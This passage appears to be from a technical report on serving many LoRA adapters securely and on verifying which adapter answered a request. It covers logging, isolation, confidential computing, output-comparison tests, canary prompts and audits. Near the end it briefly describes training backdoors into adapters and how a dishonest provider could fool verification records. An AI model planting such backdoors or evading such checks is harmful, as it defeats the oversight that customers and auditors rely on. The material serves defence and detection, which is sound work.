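The last control is a log entry for each request. It should include the caller, the adapter name, the version the gateway selected, and the fingerprint of the weights the GPU used. Neither engine's adapter guide describes such an entry. vLLM's security guide recommends logging at the proxy, but a proxy can record only what it sent to the engine.

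The fingerprint is useful only if it comes from the slot, not the request. In the earlier example of a stale mapping, a customer asked for adapter A, which was in slot 1, but the engine used slot 0, which held C. A log that copied the adapter's name from the request would show A. If the engine stored a fingerprint beside each slot and logged the one that matched the token's index, the log would show C. The engine could also compare that fingerprint with the version the gateway had approved and refuse to return the answer if they differed. Comparing two short values should take very little time.

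This log could still miss a slot that holds part of an old adapter, because the engine would have computed the fingerprint from the new adapter's files. Detecting the leftover data would require hashing the GPU's buffers after the copy.

### Letting software choose among permitted adapters

Some services let software choose the adapter, which makes access control harder because the caller never names one. *SEQR* (Fleshman and Van Durme, 2025) builds on AdapterSwap, an earlier system that uses adapters to control access to training data. In AdapterSwap, the operator divides the data by who may read it and trains a separate adapter on each part. A user's requests run only with adapters trained on data that the user may read. If the operator later has to delete some data, only the adapter trained on that data needs retraining.

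The service still has to choose the permitted adapter that best suits a prompt. One option is to train a router on examples from every part of the data, but someone with access to that router might be able to extract information about data they aren't allowed to read. SEQR avoids training a router. An adapter tends to react more strongly to text that resembles its training data, and SEQR measures this reaction as the length of the vector BAx.

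Computing that vector for every adapter takes a lot of computation, so SEQR gives all the adapters the same A, which it sets at random and never trains. The server computes z = Ax once. It also splits each adapter's B in advance into two factors, B = QR, where Q preserves the length of any vector it multiplies. Bz therefore has the same length as Rz, and R is only an r by r matrix. For 1,000 rank-8 adapters on a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, Fleshman and Van Durme calculate that choosing an adapter takes 64,000 operations, compared with 66 million for the direct method. Across ten tasks, adapters with a shared A were about as accurate as ordinary ones.

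Fleshman and Van Durme prove that this shortcut finds the adapter with the strongest reaction, but that adapter isn't always the right one. When the adapters shared A, one that was trained to classify encyclopedia entries had the largest average reaction whatever the text. SEQR corrects for this by subtracting each adapter's typical reaction and dividing by its usual spread.

The method scores every adapter on its list without checking permissions, so the operator has to remove forbidden adapters before scoring starts. It also chooses adapters separately for each vector, so one request can use several, and a log with a single adapter fingerprint per request would be incomplete. The same prompt could also produce different cached state for two users with different permissions, so the cache key would need to include the list of permitted adapters. The points about logging and caching are inferences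 from the design.

### How much separation does each deployment buy?

The main drawback of stronger separation is higher memory use. For example, suppose 20 tenants each have a rank-16 adapter for a base model of 8 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, the base takes 16 GB. The median adapter in Kliukovkin's census takes about 84 MB on the GPU, so all 20 add 1.7 GB. The figures below are for weights only.

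| Deployment | What tenants still share | Weights for 20 adapters |
|---|---|---|
| Shared base, shared cache | The engine, its queue, and cached state for the same adapter | 17.7 GB |
| Shared base, separate cache for each tenant | The engine and its queue | 17.7 GB |
| Separate process for each tenant | The gateway, and possibly GPUs and storage | 322 GB |
| Merged copy for each tenant | The gateway, and possibly GPUs and storage | 320 GB |
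| Dedicated hardware for each tenant | The gateway | 320 GB, on at least 20 GPUs |

In the shared setup, the GPU memory that adapters use depends on the number and size of the slots. With eight slots, only 0.7 GB of adapters is on the GPU at a time, and the rest stay in system memory. The engine sizes every slot for the highest rank it allows, so if one tenant needs rank 128, twenty slots take 13.4 GB instead of 1.7 GB.

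Giving each tenant a separate cache adds little overhead in this example, because each tenant has its own adapter and vLLM already keeps cached state separate for each adapter. On a Llama model of this size, the cached state for 2,000 tokens of shared instructions takes about 262 MB, so 20 copies take 5.2 GB with or without a salt. The salt adds overhead only where several tenants use the same adapter or the plain base model, which is also where it is needed to keep their caches apart.

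Giving each tenant a separate process removes the shared slot table and confines a crash to one tenant. It also limits the harm from leftover data. NixOS lists a vLLM flaw, present from version 0.5.5 until 0.23.1rc0, that affected models in GGUF, a compressed file format. vLLM reserved GPU memory for a result without clearing it and then filled only part of it, so the rest could contain data from another user's request. In a process that serves one tenant, the leftover data would mostly be that tenant's own.

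Separate processes can still share more than the operator intends. vLLM loads compiled code from its cache directory without verifying it, so a tenant who could write to another tenant's cache directory might be able to run code in that tenant's process. If the processes run on one Ray cluster, vLLM treats the whole cluster as equally trusted and by default copies settings, including storage passwords, from the main process to the workers.

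When an adapter is merged into its own copy of the base model, there is no adapter to drop or confuse at request time, though the gateway can still send a request to the wrong copy. Fireworks AI offers this as "live merge", with one adapter per deployment, and recommends it for anyone serving a single model. The alternative, multi-LoRA, puts many adapters on one deployment. Fireworks reports that this often makes the time to first token 10–30% longer and lowers maximum throughput under load. The number of adapters makes little difference.

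Fireworks does not allow multi-LoRA with compressed weights, but it can compress a merged copy to one byte per parameter, or 8 GB. Two merged copies then take 16 GB, slightly less than a shared base with two adapters. Twenty merged copies take 160 GB, nine times as much as a shared base with 20 adapters. Fireworks also warns that a customer who compresses a merged model with the wrong scheme can silently reduce its quality.

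Each copy also needs memory for its own cached state, and a GPU reserved for one tenant sits idle when that tenant sends no requests. This idle time makes dedicated hardware the most expensive option in the table, but it is the only one that rules out delays from other tenants' work on the GPU. A service could combine arrangements by merging its safety-critical adapters into separate copies and leaving the rest on a shared base.

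### Protecting an adapter from the operator

All these controls require tenants to trust the operator. A company that offers a specialised adapter may not want the cloud provider to see the adapter's weights, and the company's clients may not want the company or the provider to see their prompts. Confidential computing addresses this with processor features that encrypt a virtual machine's memory and prevent the host from reading it. Intel calls its version Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and the protected virtual machine a trust domain.

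In *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX*, Li, Ma and Yan (2026) built a service that runs one private adapter in a trust domain. The client and the adapter's owner each begin remote attestation by opening an encrypted connection and sending a fresh random number. The processor returns a quote, a signed statement that identifies the firmware and software running in the domain. The quote also covers the random number and the connection's public key, so nobody can replay an old quote or redirect the connection to another machine.

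If the quote matches the software the owner approved, the owner sends the key that decrypts the adapter. The service decrypts the adapter in protected memory, checks its hash, shapes, rank and scale, and passes those same bytes to the engine. The client makes its own check before sending a prompt, which the adapter's owner never sees. The adapter is also hidden from the client.

In tests, the service rejected all four kinds of altered package, including one with the wrong adapter ID and one with the wrong hash. The strict checking was inconvenient when an automatic update changed three entries in the machine's startup log, because the verifier withheld the decryption key until the researchers had confirmed the new version.

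Attestation proves that a genuine, up-to-date processor is running particular software and that the connection ends inside it. The evidence about the adapter is less direct because it depends on that software checking the adapter's hash correctly. A bug could make the check wrong even though the attestation quote correctly identifies the software version. Attestation also doesn't show that the adapter behaves safely or has any effect. Li and colleagues tested the effect separately by switching the adapter on and off for two prompts on an ordinary processor.

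Some information can still leak. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a hostile host may be able to count the processor's instructions or watch its shared caches, and that anyone on the network can observe the size and timing of messages.

The measured overhead was small. With a 0.6-billion-parameter model, requests took 6.3% longer than when the same model ran directly in the same trust domain. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the service added about 0.26 seconds to requests that took 11 seconds. Neither comparison includes the overhead of TDX itself, because the baseline also ran inside the trust domain. The answers matched token for token in every comparison.

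The larger slowdown comes from running on a CPU. In a separate test of generation speed, the 8-billion-parameter model averaged 15.1 seconds per prompt in the trust domain and 0.41 seconds on an NVIDIA H20 GPU in confidential mode, a 37-fold difference. The GPU test did not include the two-party protocol. Li and colleagues consider their design suitable for work that can wait, such as drafting minutes, and recommend confidential GPUs for interactive use of a model this size.

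If each trust domain holds only one adapter, a slot mix-up cannot reach another tenant, but every adapter needs its own copy of the base model. The 8-billion-parameter service used 29.3 GiB of memory even with compressed weights, so 20 adapters would need about 586 GiB. Li and colleagues say that putting several adapters in one domain would require separate keys and cached state for each tenant. LoRATEE, an earlier system they cite, serves several tenants by keeping their adapters in protected memory while an untrusted GPU does the base model's arithmetic.

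## How can an operator or a customer check which adapter answered?

An operator can rerun a prompt through a known copy of the adapter and compare the numbers the model computes, which can reveal small faults in any adapter. A customer usually sees only the reply's text, and sometimes the probabilities of a few tokens, so they need prompts to which the right adapter gives a recognisable answer.

### Comparing the shared server with a reference run

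The operator first loads one adapter alone, on a server with an empty cache, and sends it a fixed set of prompts. For each prompt, the operator stores the log-probabilities (the logarithms of the model's probabilities) of the most likely next tokens. These can reveal a fault that doesn't show in the text. For example, if the right adapter gives "invoice" a probability of 0.9 and the wrong one gives it 0.6, a server that always picks the most likely token returns "invoice" either way.

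A reference run on the same engine could have the same fault as the server under test, such as a loader that skips some layers. To guard against this, the operator can create another reference by merging the adapter into a copy of the base model and running the merged model in a different library.

The operator then repeats the prompts on the shared server under the conditions most likely to cause trouble.

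| Condition | How to create it | Fault it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed batch | Send prompts for several adapters and the base model at once, in random order | Token indices in the wrong order |
| Eviction | Use more adapters than slots, and load low-rank adapters after high-rank ones | A stale slot mapping, or matrices left over from the old adapter |
| Rolling update | Replace version 1 with version 2 while requests continue | Replicas that keep the old version |
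| Warm cache | Send a long prompt to one adapter, then the same prompt to another | Reuse of the wrong adapter's cached state |
| Missing adapter | Remove the adapter's files and send a request | Fallback to the base model |

With 20 adapters, there are 380 ordered pairs in which one adapter can replace another in a slot. If the replacements are random, it takes about 2,500 of them on average to cover every pair, so a short test will miss some.

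During a rolling update, every reply should match either version 1 or version 2. A reply that matches neither may combine one version's cached state with the other's weights. The warm-cache test needs prompts long enough for a shared cache tier to store, and it should cover the case where new weights are loaded under an old name. The differential omission test can check the cache key.

### How much difference is only noise?

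Two correct runs rarely give identical numbers. Computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total slightly, and the order depends partly on how many other requests are in the batch. These differences can also change the text. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) cites an experiment in which a Qwen model gave 80 different answers to the same prompt over 1,000 runs, although it always chose the most likely token.

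Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, separate noise from real changes with a simple statistic. They send the same prompt to two servers several times and average each token's log-probability. If aᵢ and bᵢ are the two averages for token i, and m tokens appear in the results, the statistic is

S = (1/m) Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|.

To estimate how large S can be by chance, the test pools the results from both servers, repeatedly splits them at random into two groups, and recalculates S for each split. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give an S at least as large as the real one, the difference is significant at the 5% level. The laboratory experiments mixed 16 test prompts with 48 unrelated ones to create realistic noise.

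An operator can set a threshold for single requests in a similar way, by running one adapter many times amid other traffic and finding the difference that only one correct run in 1,000 exceeds. A test of 10,000 requests would then produce about ten false alarms. Repeating a flagged request may not show whether it was misrouted, because a stale mapping could have disappeared by then. The operator can learn more by comparing the recorded values with every other adapter's reference values, since a misrouted request should match one of them.

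The threshold also depends on which runs count as correct. When Karvonen and colleagues pooled results from A100 and H200 GPUs, their main score could not reliably detect a small change in the sampling temperature of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, though it could when both sides used the same setup. To detect small faults, the reference run should therefore use the same GPU type and engine as the shared server. The merged copy in another library is better suited to catching large faults.

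Some adapters differ too little from the base model for any threshold to distinguish the two. Aharon and colleagues found a public coding adapter whose total change to the weights measured 0.02 on a scale where they required at least 1.0. Its effect was within rounding noise, so no test of its outputs could show whether a server had applied it.

### Replaying replies from production

The operator can also check real replies after sending them. One way is to pass a stored reply through two candidate adapters, A and B, and add up the differences in log-probability over its tokens tⱼ:

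L = Σ [log p_A(tⱼ) − log p_B(tⱼ)].

If adapter A wrote the reply, L, the reply's natural log-probability under A minus that under B, should be positive on average. If the difference averages 0.05 per token, a 200-token reply gives L = 10, which makes the text about 22,000 times as likely under A as under B. The 0.05 is illustrative, because no known study has measured this difference for adapters that share a base. The check needs one pass through the model for each candidate, but Karvonen and colleagues note that reading a finished text often has three to five times the throughput of generating it.

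Token-DiFR makes a stricter comparison by also reproducing the random choices. Many engines pick a token by adding a random number to each token's score and taking the highest total. A seed determines the random numbers, so a verifier with the same seed and weights should nearly always pick the same token. In its developers' tests, over 98% of tokens matched. When the tokens differ, the method measures how far the server's token scored below the verifier's choice. Rounding noise usually causes a small gap, while the wrong weights can cause a large one.

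Karvonen and colleagues report AUC, which is 1 for a test that perfectly separates faulty runs from correct ones and 0.5 for guessing. Token-DiFR detected weights compressed to 4 bits with an AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens, but typically needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect a compressed KV cache. They did not test for a wrong adapter. If an adapter swap were as hard to detect as the compressed cache, a single reply would often be too short to reveal it. Combining replies would help only if the fault affected many of them.

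Internal values provide more evidence per token. In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the server records the 128 largest values in the model's last hidden layer once every 32 tokens and compresses them into 258 bytes. A verifier reruns the text and compares its own values with the record. For correct runs on different hardware and software, at most 28 of the 128 values differed in rough size. At least 125 differed with a different model, and at least 67 with a short hidden instruction to praise tacos. With the alarm threshold at 38 mismatches, the method made no errors.

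An adapter swap could fall anywhere between those figures. Ong and colleagues compared four separate models, not adapters, and warn that slight updates to a fine-tuned model are much harder to detect. Activation-DiFR, a related method from Karvonen and colleagues, sends a random projection of the hidden values instead. It detected 4-bit weights with an AUC above 0.999 from two tokens, but the researchers did not test it on adapters either.

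A dishonest provider could cheat such methods by generating text with a model that costs less to run and then computing the record with the right one. Accidental misrouting is easier to catch, because a server that mistakenly runs adapter C also computes its record with C.

### Finding the cause of a failed test

Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EKKA*, a June 2026 study, automate the search for the cause of silent errors in vLLM and SGLang. Their system, Ekka, uses AI agents to match each component of the faulty engine with its equivalent in a trusted implementation. It then runs the same prompt through both and calculates an error ratio for each component:

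R = ‖X_T − Y_R‖ / (‖X_R − Y_R‖ + ε).

X_T is the output of the component under test, X_R is the trusted component's output at the same low precision, and Y_R is the trusted output at full precision. The constant ε prevents division by zero. The denominator measures ordinary rounding error, so R is close to 1 for a correct component. In calibration runs on nine combinations of engine and model, 99% of correct components had ratios of 1.41 or less. Nine real bugs gave ratios from 3.13 to 1,094. Ekka uses a threshold of 1.5 and looks for the earliest component after which the ratio stays high.

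On a benchmark of 17 real errors, Ekka included the faulty component among its three suspects in 80% of single attempts. With five attempts, its success rate rose to 88%. Each diagnosis cost about $30. Ekka also diagnosed four open errors, and the engines' developers confirmed all four.

None of the 17 cases involved an adapter. The faults were in model-specific code and GPU kernels. In one, vLLM wrongly applied an attention setting to every layer of Gemma 3. Gu and colleagues consider Ekka less suitable for bugs in concurrency or in how the engine coordinates requests, a group that would include many stale mappings. Ekka might do better with skipped layers or leftover matrices if the operator can reproduce the fault, because the ratio should rise at the first affected layer.

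### Canary prompts

A customer without access to the weights can send canary prompts, whose correct answers differ recognisably between adapters. Asking the model to identify itself isn't enough. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that models could name their family and developer but gave unreliable answers about their size or precision.

A customer who controls the training data can teach the adapter a better canary, for example by adding a few examples that pair a meaningless phrase with a random code. The base model and other adapters would almost never produce that code, and a new code for each version would reveal stale weights. The same technique can create a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour triggered by a secret phrase, but here the behaviour is harmless. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, trained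 backdoors into adapters for a Gemma model with 270 million parameters, so even a small model can learn one.

A correct code doesn't prove that the whole adapter ran, because the code might still appear when some of the adapter's layers are missing. For a safety adapter, the customer should also test with prompts that the adapter refuses and the base model answers.

The number of canaries needed depends on how rare the fault is. Suppose a fraction p of requests is misrouted, and a canary reveals a misrouted request with probability q. Each canary then has a probability pq of revealing the fault, and the chance that n canaries all miss it is (1 − pq)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of at least one detection, this must be no more than 0.05, so

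n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − pq),

rounded up. When pq is small, n is roughly 3/(pq).

| Share of requests misrouted (p) | Chance that a canary reveals it (q) | Canaries needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 299 |
| 1% | 0.5 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 2,995 |
| 0.1% | 0.5 | 5,990 |

A customer who sends one canary every five minutes sends 288 a day, so reaching 299 takes just over a day and reaching 2,995 takes more than ten days.

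The customer can estimate q for a dropped adapter by sending the canary to the plain base model, but usually can't do the same for other tenants' adapters. The right adapter also has to answer the canary reliably. If it gets the canary wrong 1% of the time, about three of 299 canaries will fail even when routing is correct, as many as would fail from a real fault with p = 1% and q = 1.

A canary prompt can miss even a common fault if wrong answers to it are hard to recognize. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) mentions bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure in 2025 that affected 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests at their peak but went undetected for weeks. At that rate, 18 canaries would give a 95% chance of catching the fault if every affected answer were unmistakably wrong. If only one affected answer in 20 looked wrong, the same chance would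 require 373 canaries.

### When canaries aren't independent

The formula applies only if canaries meet the fault independently of one another. Suppose one of ten replicas holds an old adapter, and requests are spread evenly. If canaries reach replicas at random, 29 give a 95% chance of detection. But if the router sends all of a customer's canaries to the same replica, the chance is only 10%, however many the customer sends.

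Frequent canaries can miss faults that occur at a cold start, when the service has to load the adapter, because they can keep the adapter in its slot. If half of all cold starts go wrong, the customer needs to test five separate cold starts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Before each test, the customer has to leave the adapter idle until the provider evicts it, without knowing how long that takes.

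Customers can reduce these problems by sending canaries from several connections, at busy and quiet times, and after idle periods. Operators can reduce them further by sending canaries directly to each replica.

### Tests of which model an API serves

Several tests check whether a provider serves the model it advertises. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes one that needs only the text of replies. The tester sends 25 prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, then compares how often replies have the same token at the same position. If replies from the two sources match each other less often than replies from the same source do, the sources probably differ. With about ten replies per prompt and a 5% false-alarm rate, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting compressed or watermarked models. It flagged 11 of 31 commercial Llama endpoints,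 at less than $1 per audit.

Gao and colleagues also compared a base model with fine-tuned versions of it and detected the difference more than half the time, even when the fine-tuning had run for only 42 steps. This is similar to checking for a dropped adapter, but they had trained all the weights instead of a LoRA adapter.

The test is much weaker when only some requests go to the wrong model. Cai and colleagues mixed replies from a compressed 70-billion-parameter Llama model with replies from the original. When 20% came from the compressed model, the test flagged the mixture only about 5% of the time, which is about the same as its false-alarm rate. If 20% of requests were misrouted, a distinctive canary would need 14 requests for a 95% chance of detecting it, because one wrong code is evidence by itself.

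Passing the test is also only weak evidence that the provider is honest. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied Model Equality Testing to unofficial "shadow" services, warns that the test covers only the sampled prompts and can't certify that a provider is serving the right model.

Log-probabilities make the comparison cheaper and more sensitive. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues send the single letter "x" and use the log-probabilities of one reply token. They tested this on TinyChange, their benchmark of 290 slightly altered versions of five models. The method had an AUC of 0.915, compared with 0.670 for Model Equality Testing, and hourly checks for a year would cost $0.14 instead of $146. But only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter returned log-probabilities.

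TinyChange includes versions with LoRA training, and these were hard for every method to detect. This is the closest published test to a silent drop, since it compares a base model with the same model plus an adapter. The adapters were trained for 1 to 512 steps with one example per step, so a fully trained customer adapter may be easier to detect.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues reach similar accuracy from text alone by using "border inputs", prompts for which two next tokens are almost tied. Suppose the tokens have equal scores and a change in the model raises one score by δ. At sampling temperature T, that token's probability rises from 0.5 to

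1 / (1 + e^(−δ/T)).

With δ = 0.05 and T = 0.01, this is 0.993, so a tiny change in the model makes an obvious difference to the replies. If the tokens had started far apart, the same change would have had almost no visible effect. To find border inputs, the researchers send many random prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keep those that give more than one answer. This took fewer than 1,500 requests for most commercial services. The method cost a thirtieth as much as the next-cheapest text-only test.

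Border inputs are good for detecting a lasting change, such as an adapter that no longer loads. They are less useful for detecting rare misrouting, because the right adapter already gives two different answers and a wrong adapter may give one of them. They also can't distinguish a missing adapter from other changes, such as a new engine version.

*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026), an October study of services that pass requests on to other companies' models, also estimates what share of requests went to a substitute model, which would be useful for assessing misrouting. Its main benchmark has 16 models from 10 families, including several from the same family.

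No known study has tried any of these methods on two adapters for the same base. The table shows how close each one came.

| Method | What the tester needs from the provider | Reported result | Closest trial to an adapter fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Text | 77.4% median detection, 5% false alarms | Base model against fully fine-tuned versions |
| Log-probability tracking | Log-probabilities for one token | AUC 0.915 | Base model against LoRA versions |
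| Border inputs | Text at a very low temperature | Similar to the best log-probability methods | The same benchmark, including LoRA versions |
| Token-DiFR | Text and the random seed, or text at temperature 0 | AUC above 0.999 for 4-bit weights | None |
| Activation-DiFR | A record of internal values | AUC above 0.999 for 4-bit weights | None |
| TOPLOC | 258 bytes for every 32 tokens | No errors between four models | None |

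Token-DiFR, Activation-DiFR and TOPLOC also require a trusted copy of the weights. A customer who can download both the base model and the adapter could use Token-DiFR at temperature 0 without the provider's help, but this isn't possible with a closed model because its base weights aren't available.

### Can a provider prove which adapter ran?

A zero-knowledge proof would let a provider show that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the weights. Two projects with almost the same name apply the idea to LoRA. *VeriLoRA* (2025), first called zkLoRA, proves that someone carried out the fine-tuning correctly, but it doesn't prove which adapter later answers a request.

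*ZKLoRA* (Roy, Potash and Villagra, 2025) presents a way to prove that a private adapter works with a given base model. One party runs the base model and sends the vector x to the adapter's owner at each adapted layer. The owner returns BAx and later supplies a proof that the calculation was correct. Checking each proof takes 1–2 seconds, but producing one for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters takes about 48 seconds. That model had 32 adapted matrices, so producing the proofs one after another would take about 25 minutes for a test input of 15 tokens. The proofs cover only the adapter's part of the calculation, and the paper leaves proof of the complete reply to future work.

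Proving a complete reply is far slower. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that takes about 2,646 seconds per token for a 7-billion-parameter model, or roughly nine days for a 300-token reply. *zkGPT*, by Qu, Sun and colleagues, is one attempt to make such proofs more efficient. For now, hardware attestation is more practical.

### What could an outside auditor ask to see?

An auditor could begin with a list of the adapters in service that includes each one's fingerprint, its base model and how much it changes the weights. The size of the change matters because output tests can't verify an adapter whose effect is smaller than rounding noise.

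The auditor should also be able to run each adapter beside its base model. In Bulut's experiment, a language model looked for backdoors in 48 adapters that each contained one. It found none when given a one-page summary of the weight changes, but found 41 when shown which tokens each adapter made more likely on six example tasks.

To check live traffic, the auditor could choose past requests at random and ask the operator to replay them with the adapter named in the log. The operator shouldn't know in advance which requests the auditor will pick. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), a project that trained a model on computers run by strangers, used TOPLOC this way. It rewarded valid work and penalised invalid work, so cheating on any request was risky. If the replay test is reliable and all 299 sampled replies match, the auditor can rule out a misrouting rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence. The auditor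 should sample each replica separately, since a combined sample could include very few requests from a faulty one.

The replay works only if the operator has kept the prompt, the reply, the seed and the fingerprint of the weights in the slot. Prompts may contain private data, so the auditor may have to work on the operator's machines or use test traffic.

The auditor should also ask for the results of the mixed-batch, eviction, update and cache tests, run on the same engine version that customers use. The results should include the correct runs that the operator used to set the noise threshold, because a threshold based on a very wide range of hardware could hide a real fault.

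Finally, the auditor could plant faults on a test replica by swapping two adapters, removing one or leaving out some of its layers, without telling the staff who monitor the replica. If the monitoring catches all of 59 randomly chosen faults, the auditor can be 95% confident that it catches at least 95% of faults of those kinds. For a safety adapter, the planted faults should include removing the adapter without raising an error while the guard is checking harmful prompts.
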